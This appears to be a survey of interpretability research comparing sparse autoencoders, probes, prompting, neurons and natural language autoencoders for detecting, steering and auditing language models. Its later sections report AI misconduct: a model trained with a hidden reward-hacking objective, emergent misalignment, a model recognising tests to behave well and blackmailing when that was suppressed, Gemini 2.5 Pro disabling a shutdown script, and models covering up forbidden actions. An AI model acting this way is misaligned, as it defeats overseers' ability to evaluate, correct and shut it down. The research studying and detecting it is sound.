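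A dense linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on data like the training set and about 0.999 on the changed data. No single dictionary feature could fit even the training data. An SAE probe with about 20 features fitted the training data and worked on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the changed data. The researchers had expected the opposite from a good dictionary. Because the original dictionaries had been trained only on ordinary text, the researchers then fine-tuned them on chat conversations, which closed about half of the gap.

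Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the dictionary's reconstructions. Compared with a dense probe on the real activations, their AUROC was only 0.002 lower on familiar data but 0.048 lower on the changed data, or 0.039 lower after fine-tuning. These probes can use every feature in the dictionary, so the drop doesn't come from limiting them to a few. The dictionary must have failed to reconstruct some of the information that made the probe on the real activations reliable.

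Other explanations are possible. Harmful intent may depend on many concepts at once, in which case even a perfect dictionary would need many features to detect it. A dictionary may also represent a misleading correlation as cleanly as a relevant property. For example, only the harmless requests in an early version of the data included questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the classes. The dictionary helped the researchers find this problem, and they corrected it before running the comparison, so the dense probe benefited from the correction.

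The DeepMind team gave fundamental research on SAEs lower priority after this result and similar ones from other groups. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simpler methods, though they did not consider any single failure decisive. They kept dictionaries as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour and said they might return to the research if someone made progress on the main problems.

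### Detection and steering in AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering on the same concepts. For each of four layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, they took 500 concepts from the automated labels of Gemma Scope features, so every concept came with a dictionary feature that was supposed to represent it. A language model wrote texts containing each concept, and the methods that needed training received 144 labelled examples per concept.

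For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to bring the concept into its answers. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a 0 on any of the three gives an overall score of 0. A method therefore can't score well by just making the model repeat "bridge".

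| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning of a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dictionary feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
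| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Classifier that only counts words | 0.914 | not tested |

In detection, most of the dictionary's disadvantage came from choosing the wrong feature. Picking the feature that best separated the labelled examples raised its score from 0.695 to 0.917. That is about the same as the score for counting words, but still below the score for the difference of means, which takes much less computation. The high score for word counts suggests that the detection test was easy, perhaps because language models tend to use predictable vocabulary when they write texts to contain a concept.

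Choosing features by how well they detected a concept did not improve steering. The mismatch between detection and steering was greater for the linear probe, which was among the best detectors but steered worse than the dictionary features. This fits the earlier result that the direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction that represents it. Wu and colleagues attribute the dictionary's poor results partly to its automated labels, which often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas.

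### Better ways to choose features for steering

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that many features respond to a concept in the input but do little to produce it in the output. To find features that do affect the output, they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", strongly amplify one feature, and check whether the words its direction promotes become more likely. This output score requires one run of the model per feature and no labelled data. High scores were rare in early layers and common in later ones.

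On the AxBench concepts for Gemma 2 9B, discarding dictionary features with an output score below 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. LoRA, a supervised method, had corresponding AxBench scores of 0.602 and 0.580, so dictionary features seem to come close to it.

That comparison is biased in the dictionary's favour, however. Arad and colleagues took the LoRA scores from the AxBench paper but ran their own tests with newly sampled instructions and a different model as judge. In these tests, even the unfiltered features scored far above the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported, and LoRA might have scored higher too. The filter also removes the concepts whose features steer badly, while LoRA's average includes every concept. For someone who wants to steer towards one particular concept, the output score can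 help identify a feature that won't work, but it doesn't provide a better one.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed the features' labels instead. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They then matched features with the tags those features predicted best. For several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, although prompting remained better. Random features with their original labels scored about as low as in AxBench, so more lenient judging doesn't explain the improvement.

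The choice of concepts explains some of this result. Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most the 50 best matches per forum and left out rare tags. Prompting also scored higher on these tags than on the original labels, probably because the tags were simpler. Nobody ran LoRA on the tags. The study therefore shows that some dictionary features steer well and that the original labels described them poorly, but not that a dictionary will have a good feature for a concept someone else has chosen.

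Combining many features has given better results. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, August 2026) compared four such methods with two simpler ones, a difference of means and a probe direction. The comparison covered two language models and three tasks: making text more positive, making it less toxic, and controlling whether the model relies on its own knowledge or the prompt when they conflict. The SAE methods beat the better of the two simpler ones in 17 of 24 comparisons. The largest gain in detoxification was on Llama 2 7B, where the success rate was 80.8% for an SAE method and 71.4% for the probe direction.

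These methods use labelled examples to select features, and the researchers' tests combined between 100 and 1,500 features. In effect, the methods use the dictionary to remove the parts of a difference of means that seem irrelevant. This can be useful, but it no longer controls the model with one feature that a person understands. Liu, Wang and Zou also found that random changes to the selected set sometimes improved it, which they attribute partly to feature splitting. Adding features whose directions resembled those already selected raised success rates by up to 4.5 percentage points. They did not compare any of these methods with prompting.

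*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict which features will steer a model before anyone runs it. It found that a feature's similarity to its neighbours in the dictionary partly predicts how much the feature needs to be amplified, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. On Qwen3-8B, similarity predicted only whether a feature could steer the model at all.

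Weak baselines remain a problem in this research. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) reports that steering with dictionary features made 98% of continuations of neutral prompts positive, compared with 27% for LoRA. About 50% were positive without any steering, so the LoRA baseline had made the model less positive instead of more positive.

### Whether interpretable dictionaries steer better

Much of the interest in steering with dictionaries assumes that understandable features also make good controls. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, using 90 dictionaries for three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured how well automated descriptions predicted where each dictionary's features fired, and used the AxBench scale to score how well the features steered the models.

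They then compared every pair of dictionaries using Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings:

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

Wang and colleagues found that more interpretable dictionaries tended to steer better, with a Kendall's τ of 0.298. This means that the more interpretable dictionary also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries, with a τ of 0.54 when about 50 features were active. The relationship was not significant with about 520 or 820 active features.

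They also developed a way to select features by how much amplifying each one changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 for selection by output score. The gain over selection by output score was smaller on Gemma 2 9B, where the averages were 0.289 and 0.255. The researchers tried several groups of features for each dictionary and kept the group that steered best, which may account for some of the improvement.

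A dictionary's interpretability did not predict the percentage improvement in its steering score from this selection (τ = −0.07, indistinguishable from zero). The abstract describes this as the link between interpretability and steering disappearing after selection, but the result leaves open whether interpretability still matters for the final steering score. If selection doubled every dictionary's score, for example, the percentage improvement would be the same for all of them, and the more interpretable dictionaries would still steer better.

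### Whether better dictionaries close the gap

Defenders of the method can reply that these studies tested poor dictionaries, and results on artificial data give this reply some support. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), where the true features are known, the best dictionaries detected them with an F1 score of about 0.88, while logistic regression reached 0.974. A dictionary with the true features and the right strengths would score 1, so the shortfall here comes from flaws in the learned dictionaries.

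Newer designs have done little to close the gap on real models. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight kinds of autoencoder released over about 14 months and found no statistically significant improvement in probing. In July, *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reported that a new training objective brought no gain on the 113 tasks when probes could use one, two or five features, although this test covered only one pair of dictionaries for a small model. In October, *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced a design that clearly beat earlier ones on the probing tests in SAEBench but improved only marginally on the 113 tasks. A new dictionary's success on one set of concepts is therefore weak evidence that it will do better on others.

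Even an ideal dictionary might not beat a dense probe. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that a model's true features might offer only a mild advantage, and nobody can test this on a large language model without knowing what those features are.

### Whether the tests favour methods with labels

Another reply is that probes do better because they learn from labels and dictionaries don't. This is a fair objection to some comparisons. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted large errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single dictionary feature passed the researchers' tests for this concept. The probe had labels and could combine all 256 entries of the activation, so its advantage is unsurprising. Similarly, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*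 (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.998 for a supervised image classifier and at most 0.897 for combinations of dictionary features, but notes that the two did not have the same supervision.

The objection doesn't apply to the main detection studies. Kantamneni and colleagues and the DeepMind team used the same labelled examples to choose dictionary features and to train dense probes. Scarce labels gave the dictionary no advantage, even with as few as two examples. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) removes the difference in another way, by comparing transcoder features with the model's own neurons on the 113 tasks. The transcoders did consistently better only on tasks that required detecting a particular pair of adjacent tokens, and the neurons still had an average AUROC of 0.988.

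Prompting was the best steering method in AxBench, and it needs a description of the concept but no labelled examples. A lack of labels therefore can't explain why dictionary features steered worse than prompts. The objection is stronger for concepts that nobody has thought to describe, but none of these benchmarks includes any.

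## Finding causes of behaviour that nobody had named

The tests in which probes and prompts beat dictionaries all start from a concept that the researcher can name, whether the task is detection, steering or making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this explains the dictionaries' poor results. Dictionaries have done well in tasks where the researcher is looking for the concept and may not be able to list the right candidates, such as finding which properties of a headline attract clicks or what a model represents after it writes the first line of a poem.

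An "unknown" concept in this sense can be a familiar one whose effect is unknown. For example, a researcher who understands surprise may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks. A dictionary helps by supplying a list of candidate causes that is short enough to search and specific enough to be informative. If the "rabbit" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku had fired for all animals, it would have provided little evidence about whether the model plans its rhymes.

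Peng, Movva and colleagues note that, for known concepts, probes benefit from information that reconstructions lose, and prompts work well because developers train models to follow instructions. Neither advantage helps someone who doesn't know which concept to look for.

Errors in a dictionary also matter less for discovery. Suppose a feature labelled "surprise" misses a third of surprising headlines. It would make a poor detector, but it only has to suggest the idea of surprise. A person or a language model can then mark every surprising headline directly and test the idea without using the feature. However, this test only guards against false suggestions. If absorption or a small dictionary leaves a concept without a usable feature, the dictionary won't suggest that concept, and testing its other suggestions won't reveal the omission.

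The argument is also weaker because its proponents sorted the results after seeing them, and because one of their two main positive examples is their own work. They accept that dictionaries may still prove useful for known concepts, and that some researchers consider these the more important problem. Distinguishing known from unknown concepts also doesn't show that dictionaries are the best tool for discovery. That requires comparing them with other ways of finding unknown concepts, and the clearest comparison comes from the analysis of text.

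### Generating hypotheses from texts

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, introduced a method called HypotheSAEs. Suppose a researcher has thousands of headlines and the number of clicks each one received. The method proceeds as follows:

1. An embedding model turns each headline into a vector, and a sparse autoencoder trained on these vectors gives each headline a few active features.
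2. A statistical model selects the features that best predict clicks.
3. For each selected feature, a language model compares headlines that activate it strongly with headlines that don't activate it, and describes the difference in words.

Each description is a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention being shocked get more clicks". The researcher can then have a language model mark which headlines in a new sample fit the description, and check whether those headlines get more clicks.

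For the second step, researchers can use LASSO, a form of regression that chooses the weights β to minimise

(y − β0 − β1z1 − ... − βmzm)², summed over all headlines, + λ(|β1| + ... + |βm|)

Here y is the number of clicks and each z is the strength of one dictionary feature. The penalty sets most of the weights to zero and leaves a short list of features.

New data matter because a search through many features turns up some that fit by luck. If none of 10,000 features were related to clicks, about 500 would pass a significance test at the 5% level, and about 25 of those would pass again on new headlines. Someone who tests 20 hypotheses should therefore also use a stricter threshold, such as 0.25% for each, which keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%.

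Movva and colleagues first tested their method on artificial datasets where they knew which concepts determined the outcome. It recovered these concepts with an F1 score at least 0.06 higher than the baselines. On real datasets, including headlines and speeches in the US Congress, it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings. It used between a tenth and a hundredth of the computation of recent methods based on language models.

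The baselines included topic models, counts of short word sequences and asking a language model for hypotheses. Another baseline skipped the autoencoder and selected entries of the embedding vectors directly. This comparison is the most informative because the embeddings contain everything the dictionary was built from, so the dictionary's advantage must come from dividing that information into pieces that a language model can describe. Human raters also found the dictionary's hypotheses more helpful.

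A hypothesis that survives the test may still not identify a cause. For example, surprising headlines might get more clicks only because many of them are about celebrities. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this in the second step. The researcher names other variables, such as the topic, and the statistical model selects features that still predict the outcome after controlling for them. This works only for the variables the researcher thinks to include.

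*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, a 2025 economics paper, takes its features from a dictionary trained on an outside collection of texts, so that the texts under study play no part in defining them. It then applies formal tests to the whole list of features.

The same approach can reveal how language models differ and which responses people prefer. Peng, Movva and colleagues describe a comparison of two versions of OLMo 2, an open language model, in which the larger one was better at using archaic spellings correctly, such as "wood" for "would". In another study, features of model responses predicted which response people had preferred in data collected for training. People preferred toxic responses unusually often and responses that emphasised environmental sustainability unusually rarely.

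These successes are weak evidence that a dictionary has found the features the network itself uses, because a hypothesis about headlines can be correct even if the embedding model computes with directions entirely different from the dictionary's.

### Unexpected causes in language models

Other discoveries concern features that do influence a model's behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind, describes how Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando came across such features while using dictionaries to study hallucinations. Some seemed to fire on a name only if the model could recall facts about it, and others only if it could not. Steering with these features made models invent facts when they would otherwise have said they didn't know, or answer "I don't know" to simple questions. The circuit for familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that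 other models have a similar mechanism.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They first taught a model about supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors, and it also exploited others that the training had never rewarded. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

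Four teams investigated the model without knowing about the objective that the organisers had trained into it, and three found it. One source of evidence was dictionary features. Auditors could look up which features were active while the model behaved oddly, and some of these also fired on descriptions of reward models' errors. Because the organisers already knew the objective, they could check the teams' answers without relying on steering.

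Simpler methods also worked. The successful teams searched the training data and used prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective. The fourth team failed, but it could only exchange messages with the model, without its weights or training data. The game therefore shows that a dictionary can help find a hidden objective, but not that the auditors needed the dictionary. Training data may be less helpful for an objective that arises by accident, because no document would describe it.

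OpenAI researchers studied a behaviour whose cause nobody had planted. Earlier work had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues compared the activity of dictionary features before and after such training. They then steered the model with the features whose activity had increased most.

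The feature with the strongest effect fired on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it a "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced such answers. The feature's activity also helped predict which models would become misaligned. This suggests that narrow training on bad code had strengthened a general character the model had already learned from its training text.

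Researchers reached parts of the same answer by other methods. Some misaligned reasoning models referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues used a difference of means to find a direction for misalignment in a smaller open model. Removing this direction greatly reduced misalignment, even in models trained on other data. With the dictionary, researchers could also read the texts that activated the feature, which gave them a clue to what the direction represents.

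In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers looked for dictionary features that had become more active on test prompts during training, and found several for fake or suspicious content. When they subtracted a direction for recognising tests, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

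The dictionary was not essential here either. Researchers already had a name for the concept, because the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. The most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and dictionary features did not improve on it. The 8% figure is also not a reliable estimate of the model's behaviour in real use, because steering only partly solved the problem and can have side effects. Several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead to blackmail, so not mentioning tests did not prove that the model no longer recognised them.

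### Discovery without a dictionary

Researchers can also find unexpected causes by comparing models' predictions. Google DeepMind describes a project in which Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin studied what a model learns from reasoning training. They compared a reasoning model's next-token probabilities with those of the base model it came from. The large differences were concentrated at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and reconsidered an earlier step.

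When the base model continued from "Wait", it was reasonably good at reconsidering too. This suggested that the base model already had the skill but didn't use it at the right times. Venhoff and Arcuschin used the base model to write the text and the reasoning model only to determine when the base model should backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

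*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) uses a dictionary for a similar purpose. It trains a sparse autoencoder on a model's activations and treats each feature direction as a candidate reasoning behaviour, so it can find candidates that don't begin with a telltale word. But comparing predictions takes much less compute and directly shows where the two models differ.

Sometimes reading what the model writes is enough to find the cause. While working through a list of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after being told to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested confusion about whether finishing the problems or shutting down took priority. When the DeepMind researchers changed the prompt to state that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

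Each of these examples had its own question, model and method, so they don't show which method discovers the most. A direct comparison would apply different methods to the same model for the same amount of time. The auditing game came closest to this, but it had only four teams, so its results can't separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it.

### One list of features for a whole turn

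Anthropic's researchers usually start with a transcript in which a model does something worrying, then look for the features that were active. They can later use a feature they find as a probe to monitor other transcripts, or as a starting point for an attribution graph. The search is difficult because there are so many features to inspect. If 50 features are active on each token, a 400-token reply produces 20,000 feature activations, many of which concern syntax or particular words.

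For the 2026 system card of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features. In June 2026, Anthropic described another approach, turn-averaged sparse autoencoders. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson, who developed it, average the activations of all tokens in one conversation turn and train the autoencoder to reconstruct this average. With this method, the example above produces 50 active features instead of 20,000.

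The researchers trained both kinds of dictionary on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using a large collection of chatbot conversations. In one conversation, the user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model answered 95. The strongest features in the ordinary dictionary concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles, which would be more useful to someone looking for mistakes.

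Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the two dictionaries on a larger set of turns. Given only a turn's features, it picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary ones. Ordinary features are often about particular words, which makes a turn easy to identify. When asked which set of features described a turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged features 77% of the time.

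Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, and neither test measures whether the features influence the model. Averaging could also hide something that happens briefly in a long turn, as it did when it made the first Gemini probe miss short harmful requests. The method seems best suited to finding transcripts and themes to examine more closely.

### Two teams change their priorities

The Google DeepMind team had reduced its research on sparse autoencoders earlier in 2025, and in December it extended this change to interpretability as a whole. It now favours research that addresses a practical safety problem and measures progress on a task with a clear result, such as discovering a hidden goal. It advises researchers to try prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's reasoning first, and to develop complicated methods only when these fail.

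The team considers a nearly complete account of a network's computation far out of reach. It says that dictionary learning has made limited progress towards one at best, and that the approximation error does not seem to be going away. It also cites as obstacles features spread across several layers, and self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers remove one. Models that use tools and work over many steps make the task even harder. The team does not rule out success with more time, and describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several.

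The team spent much of 2024 trying to lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and says it would have learned faster by testing dictionaries on practical tasks. A lower error is hard to interpret because nobody knows how low it must be for a dictionary to be useful for a given purpose. The team still regards sparse autoencoders as a powerful tool for discovering things that researchers didn't expect. When researchers already have a clear concept to study, the team recommends building a dataset for that concept instead of using a sparse autoencoder, which is close to the position of Peng, Movva and colleagues.

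Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later, in Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Previously, it had mainly pursued a long-term effort to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it had moved substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to study models' cognition at other levels of abstraction.

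Lindsey gives several reasons based on recent models' behaviour. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators of such incidents need to know what the model was representing when it acted, but they may be less able to learn this from its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

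This weakens one of the simple methods the DeepMind team recommended, which is reading the model's reasoning. That method explained why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown, but it would have failed if the reasoning had not shown the model's confusion. Both teams have moved away from full decomposition as their main goal, while the need to examine activations has grown. Probes can meet part of that need, but only when investigators know what to look for, and dictionaries remain one way to find that out.

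## Single neurons and descriptions in words as alternatives

An investigator who doesn't know what to look for has two alternatives to a dictionary, which are to return to the network's own neurons and describe what each one does, or to train a language model to describe activations in ordinary English. Anthropic introduced its version of the language-model approach in May 2026, and Goodfire, an AI company, made a new case for neurons in October and November of that year.

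"Neuron" in this debate means a unit inside an MLP. An MLP reads from the residual stream, a running total that carries information between layers, and adds its output to it. Many of the dictionaries described so far decompose the residual stream, so findings about MLP neurons don't automatically apply to those dictionaries.

### Rereading the famous examples

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata helped publish this example in 2020. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* called the cats-and-cars description a misreading and described the neuron as a detector of V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate it, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. The new description therefore predicts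 responses that "cats or cars" does not. Cammarata clarified in a revision that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

Superposition would explain such a neuron as storing unrelated features that rarely occur together. Cammarata instead proposes recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns one pattern and then related ones during training. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes another case, a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words.

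Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as all cars, rather than several unrelated ones. The small networks of Elhage and colleagues stored unrelated features together, but these artificial features had nothing in common that a neuron could have generalized over.

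For language models, Cammarata counts "poles" instead of neurons. A neuron in the Qwen models multiplies two weighted sums of the MLP's input x, after passing the first through SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

If g·x is 3, the activation a is about 5.7 when u·x is 2 and about −5.7 when u·x is −2. The positive and negative poles can have different roles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main role, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related roles, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

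These percentages depend on how far into a neuron's weaker activations one looks. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to subjects including other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the era. Depending on how strict one is, this could count as several topics or as one topic with offshoots. Cammarata acknowledges this and advises against relying on a single score.

Comparisons with older figures are also difficult. In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now assigns one main meaning to about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. Better tools could explain much of this increase, but the standard for success changed too. The 90% figure comes from a different model, and thezvi points out that comparing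 it with 1.7% isn't like for like.

### Removing weak activations

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on every token, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%.

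If the loss started at 2, for example, it would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct next token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. That is a modest change given how many activations were removed. Tigges and colleagues conclude that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which is a reason to focus on these activations when describing the neurons.

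However, the test left out a shared expert, which processes every token. It kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and all of those in the shared expert, or about 18% of the model's active neurons (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%.

inneratom-ai then applied this limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These neurons are spread over all layers, so one can't compare the totals directly with the few hundred active features of a dictionary for one layer. Explaining a single answer may also take far fewer neurons than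 preserving all of a model's predictions. inneratom-ai credits the research organisation Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful.

Some of the apparent simplicity may come from the router. A neuron in an expert that receives only computer code can't respond to poetry, even if its weights would allow it. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router's groups. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

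### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues studied what neurons do by tracing which earlier neurons activate each one and which later neurons use its output. They grouped these patterns into modes, each corresponding to one role. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode with nearly all the causal influence. Others had a few, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them.

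With these descriptions, a judge model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The test is easy, because an overly broad description, such as "American states" for the Colorado neuron, would do almost as well. A judge that is accurate on a balanced test can also raise many false alarms on ordinary text. If a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, only about 2% of the passages it picks will activate the neuron.

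The simulation test asks more of a description. A model uses the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. The researchers measure how much of the damage from removing the neuron these predictions repair:

score = damage repaired by the simulation / most damage that could be repaired

The average score was 73%. If removing a neuron caused 100 units of damage and at most 80 were repairable, this score would mean the simulation repaired about 58. The test shows that descriptions capture much of what strong activations contribute, but not that they account for 73% of everything a neuron does. In another test, agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This would be less likely if the descriptions only listed each neuron's known examples.

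Neurons should also be compared with random directions (arbitrary mixtures of neurons). If descriptions of random directions worked equally well, the results would reflect the skill of the agents or the structure of text more than anything special about neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of neurons' roles, but the 95% and 73% figures don't measure an advantage over such baselines. In earlier controls, descriptions also scored well for dictionaries trained on networks with random weights, which is a reason for caution.

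### What clear neurons would leave unexplained

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but said it didn't significantly change the field's overall picture. IBTimes UK reports that Nanda considers the essay's definition of a single meaning too loose and still sees several of its examples as polysemantic. Hindustan Times adds a second objection, that understanding part of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete account. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something dangerous only in combination with another neuron, and the number of combinations is enormous.

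The results also don't rule out superposition elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, because compression is much more necessary in the residual stream and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, Goodfire could be correct about neurons while researchers still need dictionaries, or something similar, to read the information that passes between them.

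Earlier results showed that neurons were harder to describe than dictionary features but detected known concepts nearly as well as transcoder features on most classification tasks. Someone studying an MLP can therefore reasonably start with its neurons and train a dictionary only if the neurons prove inadequate.

### Turning activations into text and back

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, replaces the dictionary with text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two modified copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation AR(z). Training tries to minimise the average squared error:

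L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Gradients can't pass through the text, so the researchers train the verbalizer with reinforcement learning. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and those that lead to better reconstructions get higher rewards. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to turn each description back into the original activation.

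This objective doesn't require the text to make sense to a person, so the researchers first train both copies on another Claude model's summaries of text, and later penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. After the first stage, reconstructions typically explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%.

In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model replied, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. This led the researchers to suspect something nobody had asked about before, that some training examples were faulty because someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. They later confirmed this without relying on the NLA, by finding such examples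 in the data.

The text can also guide interventions. When Claude was writing a rhyme that ended in "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit references in the description to mouse equivalents. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, Claude stopped writing "rabbit", but only about half of the attempts succeeded, and some answers were odd. The description had captured something that influenced the rhyme, but not a complete plan that researchers could cleanly replace.

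### Hidden suspicions and hidden objectives

Anthropic also used NLAs to look for signs that Claude recognised a test without saying so. The researchers chose 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the NLA's description of any of them referred to an evaluation. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this method flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, although Claude never said there that it suspected a test. It flagged 26% of transcripts from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

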